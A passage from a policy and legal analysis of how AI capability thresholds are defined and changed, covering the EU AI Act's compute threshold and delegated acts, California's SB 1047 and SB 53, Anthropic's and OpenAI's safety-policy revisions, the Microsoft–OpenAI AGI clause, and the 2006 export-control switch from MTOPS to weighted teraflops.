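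The best argument that the Commission may change the metric rests on the wording of Article 51(3), which covers "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" even though only paragraph 2 contains a figure. If "threshold" meant only a number of operations, the reference to paragraph 1 would be empty, so the drafters may have meant the word to include the means of judging capability. Under Recital 111, thresholds should also be strong predictors of capability. If the Commission found that compute no longer predicted much, keeping it would arguably defeat the law's purpose. Changing the metric would also preserve the legislature's politically important choice to place extra duties on the most capable models.

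A court case about vacuum cleaners gives this argument some support. An EU directive required energy labels to inform buyers about consumption "during use", and the Commission, by delegated act, chose a test with an empty dust container. Dyson sued, and in 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the act because the test did not reflect normal use, which the court treated as an essential element of the directive. The method had to measure what the legislature cared about. By analogy, "high-impact capabilities" would be the essential element of Article 51, and compute would be a way of measuring them that the Commission could replace with a better one.

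The argument against replacement follows the wording more closely. The Commission may "amend" thresholds but only "supplement" benchmarks and indicators, and Recital 111 similarly provides for adjusting the threshold over time and then supplementing it with benchmarks. Neither passage mentions replacing one with the other. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Parliament v Commission* (Case C-286/14, 2016) that a power to supplement a law allows the Commission to fill in detail but not to alter what the legislature wrote. The examples of technical change in Article 51(3), better algorithms and more efficient hardware, are also reasons to adjust a compute figure, though they could equally be reasons to abandon one. Read literally, the reference to paragraph 1 would let the Commission rewrite the capability test, which is the only thing in that paragraph that resembles a threshold. The Commission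 cannot have the power to rewrite the central test of the law, and the reference seems at least as likely to be a drafting slip.

The leading case on essential elements is C-355/10, *Parliament v Council* (2012). The Schengen Borders Code, the EU's law on crossing its external borders, allowed the Council, which represents the member states' governments, to add non-essential rules on border surveillance. The Council used this power to adopt rules for joint patrols at sea, under which guards could stop and board ships and take the people on them to a country outside the EU. The Court annulled the rules but left them in force until the EU replaced them. It held that a measure is essential if it requires political choices between conflicting interests, and that powers which interfere seriously with fundamental rights may also need the legislature's involvement. Courts decide whether an element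 is essential on objective grounds, so the legislature can't make it non-essential just by labelling it that way.

Choosing a benchmark is very different from boarding a ship, but it would decide which companies have duties backed by fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Judging by the Joint Research Centre's data, the choice would free some companies from those duties and impose them on others. It could also remove the trigger that applies before training ends. An opponent would call those political choices. The Commission would answer that Parliament and the Council made them when they wrote the capability test, and that the Commission is only applying that test.

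The nearest precedent on a change of measurement concerns diesel cars. A 2007 regulation limited their emissions of nitrogen oxides to 80 milligrams per kilometre, and manufacturers showed compliance in a laboratory test. Because cars emitted far more on the road, the Commission introduced a road test in 2016. It allowed road results of up to 2.1 times the limit at first (168 milligrams) and 1.5 times later (120 milligrams). Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued. The General Court held in 2018 that the limit was an essential element of the regulation and that the Commission had in effect changed it, although the regulation still said 80. In 2022 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside because the cities had no right to bring the case, so it did not settle whether the Commission had the power to make the change.

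The diesel ruling is therefore a weak precedent. The Commission also has more power here, because the AI Act expressly lets it amend thresholds, whereas the emissions regulation did not let it amend the limit. Still, the General Court judged the conversion by its effect, even though the number had not changed. If the Commission moved to a capability score, it could face the same complaint about the new level, even if it was free to choose the new metric.

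On the present wording, the Commission could probably add a benchmark score as a second ground for presuming high-impact capabilities, while keeping the compute threshold. Deleting the compute threshold would carry a real legal risk. The Commission might try to get the same result by raising the threshold to, say, 10^30 FLOP, which no developer is close to, so that only the benchmarks would matter in practice. Formally, this would be one amendment and one supplement, but a court that judged by effects would probably treat it as a replacement.

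### Who can stop the Commission

Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from every member state, adopts the delegated act, and sends it to Parliament and the Council at the same time. They have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which depends on both the number of governments and their populations. Either institution can stop the act by objecting, for any reason, but neither can amend it. Either may also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. The legislature granted that power for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal.

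A member state's government thus has much less control than a party to an ordinary treaty. It cannot veto a new threshold alone, and its parliament does not ratify it. It gave its consent in 2024, and silence during the three months counts as acceptance. The government or the European Parliament can still ask the Court of Justice to annul the act afterwards on the ground that the Commission exceeded its powers. A company can also sue, but it first has to show that the act affects it directly.

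Forcing the Commission to act is harder. Sweden managed it in 2015, when the General Court ruled that the Commission had broken EU law by not adopting scientific criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones. But the law in that case had set a date. Article 51(3) requires an update only "when necessary", so anyone suing over the AI threshold would first have to prove that an update had become necessary.

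### Changing the covered set through guidance

Without adopting a delegated act, the Commission can also affect which models cross the threshold by explaining how to count training compute. Its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But providers have a strong reason to follow the guidelines, because the Commission enforces the rules.

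The EU's count includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but only if the data are not publicly accessible, according to the European Commission's summary of the guidelines. The provider need not count the training of the model that generated the data. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on training and another 2 × 10^24 on generating data. The model is covered if the data are private, because the total is 1.1 × 10^25, but not if they are public, because only the 9 × 10^24 counts. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to exclude synthetic data entirely, arguing that developers rarely use a whole generated dataset and cannot isolate the computation behind the part they keep. Under that change, some models would no longer have been covered,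 even though the threshold stated in the law would still have been 10^25 FLOP.

The guidelines also set thresholds for modifying models. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure and the original has systemic risk, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24. This fallback is tied to the main threshold, so a delegated act that raised the threshold to 10^26 would also raise the fallback tenfold. If the act replaced compute with a test score, the Commission would have to write a new rule for modifications, because a third of a benchmark score has no obvious meaning.

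### The dispute over an update

In January 2025, France wanted the Commission to update the threshold by 2 August, when the duties would start, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025), a report for the regulatory news service MLex. Germany took a similar position. Both governments wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported both a revised threshold and a mechanism for rebutting the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify the EU's digital laws.

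The industry submission asked for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, also before August 2025. It described capability evaluations as the best metric in principle, but proposed them only as an optional alternative to compute for now, because benchmarks saturate quickly and developers have no standard way to run them. It matters who holds that option, because if providers did, those with models above the compute threshold would choose evaluations whenever the results released them from duties, and those with models below it would never choose them. The more accurate metric would then be used only where it reduced a company's duties.

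Some critics object to using any single number. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), a paper from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, describes the compute thresholds as a departure from the neutral, context-based approach that the Act originally took to AI systems. That argument supports something closer to the Annex XIII criteria more than it supports replacing FLOP with a single benchmark score.

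The Commission has moved slowly. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), drawing on MLex's reporting, describes an internal note from early February 2026 that put a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the matters that could wait. So the Commission was giving the compute threshold priority over the capability route. By April it still had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

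Parliament and the Council could have replaced the metric when they amended the Act in 2026, since the limits on delegated acts do not bind the legislature. But the amendments mainly gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains that the amendments neither suspended nor postponed the duties for general-purpose models. In September 2026 the Act still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission does not appear to have published a delegated act changing it. The governments that asked for an update wanted a higher number, and no public account shows them asking for a different metric.

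### Whether the capability route works

If the EU already has a capability threshold, the Commission would probably use it for at least some models below 10^25 FLOP. It does not appear to have announced any designations so far, or to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. This may only be because the system is new. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026, and *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported just beforehand that the 60-member scientific panel had held its first meeting.

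ESM3, one candidate for designation by the Commission, shows how difficult that route can be. It is a family of protein-design models made by the American company EvolutionaryScale. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps toward a biological attack easier, but stresses that these judgements are subjective. It puts ESM3's training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the threshold. Article 51 would let the Commission designate such a model anyway, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output to consider.

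Only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk under the Act. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 works with proteins and takes no instructions in human language, and Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it at present. They attribute their compute figure to the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, but the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token gives only 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for a model of that size. Their larger figure probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters. If so, the small version, which anyone can download, falls below even the 10^23 criterion. A capability score in Article 51 would not bring it under the systemic-risk rules, because the Commission would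 still have to find that it was general-purpose.

### California: an agency's number or a legislature's definition

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figure by regulation, without a new vote in the legislature. The bill did not allow the agency to use another metric, and the cost condition would have stayed in the statute. DeepSeek put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.6 million, so the agency could not have brought that model under the bill by lowering the compute figure.

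Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued mainly that, by concentrating on the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compares thresholds based on the developer's size, the cost of training, the model's properties, and its impact once in use. The experts found compute the most attractive of the cost measures, because a developer can calculate it early and others can check it to some degree. But compute measures the resources used to train a model rather than the harm it may cause, so they advised combining it with other metrics for most purposes. They also wanted lawmakers to provide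 for replacing a metric as well as for updating its level, a distinction that Article 51(3) of the EU's Act leaves unclear.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward it. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. The department can recommend a different metric, which the agency in SB 1047 could not, but it cannot itself change the metric or the number. Only a new statute can do that, which requires a majority in both houses and the governor's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

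The department must also consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour compute over a capability score, so the department has statutory reasons to keep compute as the metric even though it is free to recommend another.

California has no equivalent of the EU's presumption. Under SB 53, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if it performs badly, and its developer cannot use test results to contest that classification. The state also cannot designate a more capable model that was trained with less compute. To cover such a model, the legislature would have to change the definition for every developer, and it is free to ignore the department's advice.

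## Company safety policies and the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, changed the thresholds in its safety policy six times between 2023 and July 2026 without needing anyone outside the company to agree. OpenAI and Microsoft had to negotiate every change to their threshold because it was in a contract.

### Anthropic's first triggers

In the September 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised stricter safeguards, grouped into "AI Safety Levels", as its models gained more dangerous capabilities. Effective compute determined when the company had to test a model, and the results determined which safeguards the model needed.

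Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the number of FLOPs a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. The company had to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It planned to estimate effective compute by tracking capability, for example how well a model predicts text it has not seen, so the testing trigger was already partly a capability measure.

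Anthropic designed the tests to give early warning. It aimed to set each pass mark at a point where a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If a model scored just below the mark, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and would still have to grow by another factor of 1.5 to reach the danger point.

Under its policy, Anthropic would treat a model as showing early signs of being able to replicate on its own if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeds one time in ten on each of the policy's five sample tasks has a 77 per cent chance of passing at least three of them with ten independent tries per task, but a chance of under 1 per cent with a single try. Anthropic could therefore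 have kept the 50 per cent threshold and still exempted nearly all such models from the stricter safeguards by allowing only one try per task.

### From fixed tests to judgement

Anthropic's board must approve each new version of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors. The Trust cannot veto the policy. The first version arguably required the same procedure for a change of test, but Anthropic's staff replaced the sample autonomy tasks without it. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that the policy could be read as requiring a formal update, but maintains that the new tasks were a stronger test. The company also finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that none of this had created more than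 minimal risk.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, permitted such substitutions. Staff now had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, using whichever tests they thought best. Informal estimates replaced the sixfold margin, and the three-month interval became six months. The autonomy threshold changed in its consequence as well as its metric. A model that reached the old mark would get further tests instead of automatically needing stricter safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities in question didn't justify them.

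SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates company safety policies, called version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy a step backwards because it replaced measurable thresholds with qualitative descriptions. The criticism is fair with regard to outside checking, since an outsider can verify a pass mark more easily than a judgement. Anthropic also had a good reason for the change, because fixed tests go out of date. But the revision moved the choice of test from the board to the staff, so later changes to the measuring procedure would no longer appear as changes to the policy.

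The table lists the main changes to what Anthropic's thresholds measure, with the reasons given in the company's update log and the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Measured before | Measured after | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Results on tests named in advance | The staff's overall case that a model is far enough from each threshold | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious |
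| 2.1, March 2025 | Ability to advance AI research significantly | Two levels: doing an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically accelerating progress | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Those two levels | Ability to fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Levels set in advance had proved ambiguous |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Progress", without saying whose or in what | Progress in AI capabilities overall | Readers had found the wording unclear |
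| 3.3, May 2026 | Significant help to weapons teams, for damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Ability to replace scarce specialists, for damage at least comparable to that of COVID-19 | To track the threat more closely |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Overall progress, without saying what happens if other factors slow it | An actual doubling of the overall rate | Gains that only offset a slowdown need not lead to acceleration |

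Anthropic removed the entry-level researcher threshold in version 3.0, two weeks after announcing that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than the company liked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, note that crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Removing the threshold therefore released the company from a duty it might soon have had, and a critic could reasonably call that a weakening. In Anthropic's favour, it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and version 3.0 requires regular risk reports on all its publicly released models.

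In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave biology as an example of ambiguity. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those results didn't prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

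Version 3.0 also has no effective-compute trigger. Anthropic must instead publish a risk report every three to six months and add an analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable. Williams and Freund do not list this change, although it replaced a numerical trigger with a schedule and a judgement. Whether the new rule is looser depends on how fast models improve. In an example in the July policy, effective compute rises ninefold in a normal year. At that rate a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so a report would be due before the old trigger was reached. If two years of progress happened in one, effective compute could rise ninefold in the six months allowed between reports, which is more than the fourfold rise that set off the old trigger.

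The April revision shows how a clarification can narrow a threshold. Version 3.0 could have meant that AI doubled researchers' productivity or that it doubled the overall rate of progress. Anthropic chose overall progress, which is harder to double because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. The company wrote in its log that the revision did not significantly change the policy's substance, but it acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the changelog. Governments that call a new metric an interpretation of a treaty face the same doubt about whether the change is substantive.

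Under the May revision, a model now has to replace a rare specialist, which is harder than giving significant help, but the weapons in question no longer have to be far more destructive than COVID-19. The revision could therefore add some models to the covered set and remove others.

In July, Anthropic narrowed the research threshold again. If progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI tools, and the tools only brought it back to normal, Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed, even though the tools had doubled the rate compared with what it would have been. The July policy also includes an alternative test, which is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The revisions from April to July do not appear to have attracted much public criticism. Most of the criticism in 2026 concerned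 a change of duty.

### The pause pledge

Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a release whenever it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It dropped that general pledge in version 3.0, though it still promises to delay highly capable models in certain cases, such as when it is clearly ahead of all its competitors. It also turned some of its planned safeguards, such as protecting models from theft by hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic could have made all these changes without altering any threshold.

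Anthropic's main argument for dropping its pledge to pause was that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would continue and set the pace. Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, but they think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also point out that the pledge was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote in the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. On balance, they prefer an openly stated limit to a promise the company would not keep, and they note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

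A duty attached to a threshold can also affect how honestly a company measures its models. If crossing the threshold might force a pause, the company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed it. Williams and Freund report this as one of the justifications for the rewrite. The same threshold might therefore work better if crossing it had fewer consequences.

California law now slightly limits this freedom. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. Anthropic uses a separate compliance document to meet such requirements, so rewriting the Responsible Scaling Policy does not in itself change the company's legal duties.

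### The Seoul commitments and OpenAI's framework

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and China's Zhipu AI, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it had chosen them. They may define these thresholds by capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the conditions in which people use the model. They should take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, but none of them has a veto.

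The signatories therefore have no common metric to preserve. A company can move from compute to test scores, or from test scores to a written argument, without breaking a shared term, provided it can still tell whether a model has crossed its threshold. Dropping a pause pledge is harder to reconcile with the commitments. Signatories promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic could reply that it sets its own thresholds and may take competitors' behaviour into account. That reply would be hard to defend if Anthropic published a report describing a model's risks as unacceptable and released the model anyway, which Williams and Freund consider possible under version 3.0.

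Other people may still have relied on the old terms. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic, and they worry that some will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken theirs. Anthropic's first policy also required its distribution partners to agree by contract to the same or similar safety measures. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pause pledge may feel misled, but probably cannot hold the company to the 2023 text.

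OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The 2023 version rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four risk areas and called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute. The 2025 version kept only the high and critical levels. It also stopped formally tracking persuasion, the area in which GPT-4o had received its highest risk rating, medium. OpenAI said it would handle that risk through its usage rules and other measures. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that the company had also cut back its promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models. OpenAI also changed its obligations under the framework by reserving the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It did not need the other Seoul signatories' consent for any of these changes.

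### The AGI clause

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained a threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that neither company could rewrite alone. This commercial threshold determined which technology Microsoft could use and, later, how long OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft. It was not a safety limit, and crossing it would not have required OpenAI to test or secure anything.

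Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and its board would decide when the company had built AGI. Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. OpenAI could therefore limit Microsoft's rights by deciding that a vague test had been met.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies also contained a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. *Wired* reported in 2025 that the contract called this "sufficient AGI", kept the board's test alongside it, and required Microsoft to approve any finding under the financial test. The companies have not published the clause, so these details depend on press reports.

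The two tests shared a name but measured different things. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular assistant that does most jobs worse than people, or build a system that outperforms people at most work and earn much less because competitors push prices down. The financial test would still have required a forecast, even though it sounds more objective, because it measured the ability to generate profits.

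In September 2025 the companies signed a non-binding memorandum, and on 28 October they announced a binding agreement. It required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) stated that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period. The verification requirement changed the measuring procedure, apparently without changing the metric. Willison (2026), a software developer who has traced the clause's history, quotes a joint statement from February 2026 in which the companies confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI remained the same.

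They also reduced how much depended on the panel's decision. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, according to TBPN Digest's *Microsoft and OpenAI restructure their partnership* (2025). Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, according to Lockwood's summary of the terms. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. The companies said only that these thresholds were far larger than the systems then used to train leading models.

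The following table shows what each side gave up when the test changed.

| Change | New test | Microsoft gave up | OpenAI gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit, alongside the board's test | Not public | Sole control over a finding under the new test |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and a panel verifies it | Its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing | The final say on AGI, and $250 billion in new purchases of Microsoft's cloud services |
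| April 2026 | Payments last through 2030, whatever the technology can do | Its exclusive licence, and revenue payments without a cap | Microsoft's revenue payments, and the chance to end its own early by reaching AGI |

Many of these concessions had nothing to do with measuring AGI. In October 2025 OpenAI also wanted Microsoft to support turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The package included that support and let OpenAI serve American national security customers on any cloud. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, judged that Microsoft appeared to have won substantial concessions. A party whose consent is necessary can ask for concessions of any kind in return, and Anthropic's board never faces such demands when it edits a threshold.

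By April 2026 OpenAI had a reason to renegotiate with Microsoft again. It had agreed to use Amazon's chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute that deal, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft. Under the amendment of 27 April, OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider. It still pays Microsoft the same share of revenue, up to an undisclosed total. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts that share at 20 per cent.

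The announcement described these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft both take this to mean that the AGI clause is gone, although the companies did not say so directly. At least for the payments, a date has replaced the AGI test, so the companies no longer need to agree on what AGI is to know when the payments end. However, OpenAI must keep paying through 2030 even if it builds AGI before then, unless it reaches the cap first.

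## Computer export controls and the change from MTOPS to weighted teraflops

In December 2005, the forty governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to replace the metric used to decide which computers needed an export licence. The Arrangement coordinates controls on conventional weapons and on goods with both civil and military uses. Its members, who include the United States, Japan and Russia, decide by consensus. Their decisions aren't binding under international law, so the Vienna Convention's amendment rules don't apply. Each government writes the agreed control lists into its own law and decides for itself whether to license a sale.

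MTOPS and weighted teraflops both measure a computer's speed, whereas AI thresholds count the total operations used in training. The change is still the closest precedent for changing an AI threshold, because officials had a similar complaint that ordinary hardware had improved so much that they could no longer use MTOPS to identify the machines they worried about.

### Why MTOPS became a poor guide

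From 1991, American exporters rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They calculated the speed of each processing unit, adjusted it for the length of the numbers the unit handled, and added the results, giving less weight to every unit after the first.

The adjustment for length was 1/3 + (number of bits)/96, so an operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full and one on 32-bit numbers counted as two-thirds. The formula used the highest result, so a processor that could do twice as many 32-bit operations as 64-bit ones was rated a third above its 64-bit speed. By the 2000s, cheap processors had special instructions for short numbers in sound and video. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the US rule that introduced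 the new metric, counting these short operations overstated a computer's scientific ability by up to a factor of two.

The formula also did not distinguish ordinary processors from those in vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers at once. The American government considered vector machines much more important for national security, and only a few companies made them. CTP was also hard to calculate. Exporters sometimes needed a manufacturer's confidential design details, and even then experts disagreed about the right figure.

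Buyers could easily get around the limit by connecting ordinary computers, each slow enough to export freely, into a much faster cluster. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in December 2000 that people had reached 70,000 MTOPS this way, when the licence limit for countries of concern was 28,000. Government and industry experts told GAO that raising the limit would not solve the problem, because MTOPS itself was no longer a valid measure. In a fact sheet published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2001), the White House described the metric as well suited to the computers of the mid-1990s.

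Officials considered several replacements for CTP, such as counting processors or factoring in the speed of a computer's memory and internal connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected these ideas because they were hard to define or required even more confidential data than CTP did.

### How the new formula works

The United States and Japan proposed Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), and the other Wassenaar members accepted it unanimously. It counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long. The exporter takes each processor's peak rate *R*, in trillions of operations per second (teraflops), multiplies it by a weight *W*, and adds up the results:

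APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other, and the total is in weighted teraflops (WT). The weights reflect the share of peak speed that each kind of machine achieved on real work, though the Bureau calls 0.3 a rough approximation. To count as a vector processor, a processor must have at least two vector units and eight registers that each hold at least 64 numbers. A designer who left out one of two vector units would therefore reduce the processor's speed and also cut its weight from 0.9 to 0.3.

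The Bureau's handbook for exporters, *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), gives peak rates for two computers from the American company Cray, the X1E with vector processors and the XT3 with ordinary ones. The table compares hypothetical versions of the two with the same raw speed.

| | Cray X1E | Cray XT3 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of processors | 52 | 180 |
| Peak rate of each, in teraflops | 0.018 | 0.0052 |
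| Total raw speed, in teraflops | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Weight | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| APP, in WT | 0.842 | 0.281 |
| Above the 2006 limit of 0.75 WT? | Yes | No |

The vector machine reaches the limit at 0.83 teraflops of raw speed and the ordinary one at 2.5.

The new metric did not bring clusters under export control. If a cluster uses a standard network such as Ethernet, the exporter counts only its fastest node (a single computer). One node in the guide has four ordinary processors and an APP of 0.00624 WT. A thousand of them would have a raw speed of 20.8 teraflops, more than 22 times that of either Cray in the table, but the cluster's APP would still be 0.00624 WT. If the manufacturer connected the same processors with its own high-performance network, the exporter would have to count them all, and the APP would be 6.24 WT. The guide says this rule is consistent with past practice under CTP. The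 government had decided to stop trying to control systems that anyone could build from parts, and to control the specialised machines it could still keep from other countries.

### From 190,000 MTOPS to 0.75 weighted teraflops

On 24 April 2006 the United States replaced its main limit of 190,000 MTOPS with 0.75 WT. The Bureau described the change as "a relaxation" and did not claim that the two limits were equivalent. At the main limit, the change released some computers from control and brought no new ones under it. The Bureau expected licence applications for such computers to fall by about 90 per cent, or six applications, over the next six months.

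GAO's legally required review, *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), found the government's case for the change incomplete. Since the limit last rose in 2002, the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for countries of concern and placed extensive conditions on their export. Under the new limit, 28 of them would have needed no licence. Defense Department officials admitted to GAO that they had not adequately documented how they arrived at 0.75 weighted teraflops.

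The Defense Department replied that many of the 29 computers were obsolete or soon would be, and that small servers made in large numbers in countries such as China would soon exceed 190,000 MTOPS. That is a reasonable argument for raising the limit, but the government could have made it without changing the metric. Because the government changed the metric and loosened the limit together, we cannot tell how much each change contributed to the release of the 28 computers. GAO had recommended replacing MTOPS and welcomed the change, but did not assess whether APP was the best replacement.

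The same rule converted several smaller limits. For those that applied only in American law, the Bureau looked for a chip with the old MTOPS value, calculated the chip's APP and rounded up. It matched the lowest limit, 6 MTOPS, to the Intel 386, a personal computer processor from the 1980s. The following table gives some of the results, and its last column shows the old limit divided by the new one.

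| What the limit applied to | Old level (MTOPS) | New level (WT) | MTOPS per WT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers for countries of concern | 190,000 | 0.75 | 253,000 |
| Licence exception for technology to develop or produce computers | 190,000 | 0.1 | 1.9 million |
| Basic control on such technology | 75,000 | 0.04 | 1.9 million |
| Foreign-made computers with controlled American chips, for Cuba, Iran and four other countries | 28,000 | 0.002 | 14 million |
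| Computers for Americans in Libya | 12,000 | 0.003 | 4 million |
| Lowest anti-terrorism control | 6 | 0.00001 | 600,000 |

The numbers in the last column differ, so the governments did more than convert units. 190,000 MTOPS became 0.75 WT in one place and 0.1 WT in another because the governments wanted to restrict the knowledge needed to build vector machines more tightly than the machines themselves. They set the 0.04 WT limit by forecasting which chips would be in production at the end of 2007.

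The Libyan limit went from 12,000 MTOPS to 0.003 WT, while the higher limit of 28,000 MTOPS became 0.002 WT. A foreign-made computer with the chip that the Bureau used for the Libyan limit would have been well below 28,000 MTOPS but above 0.002 WT, so the conversion would have tightened that rule, possibly by mistake. Even when officials try to preserve a level, the result can depend on which chip they choose and how they round.

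The Bureau kept the old formula, CTP, for certain controls on microprocessors and moved it to the chapter on electronics. For a time, American law therefore rated a complete computer in weighted teraflops and a chip inside it in MTOPS.

### Who agreed to the change

Any Wassenaar member could have blocked the new metric, but none had to ratify it. The Defense Department told GAO that it consulted Japan because Japan was the only other country producing such computers, and that the Japanese government had its own industry test the formula. American computer companies also took part through a Commerce Department advisory committee, which developed APP. The Bureau published the rule without first inviting public comment, as the law allows for rules involving military and foreign affairs.

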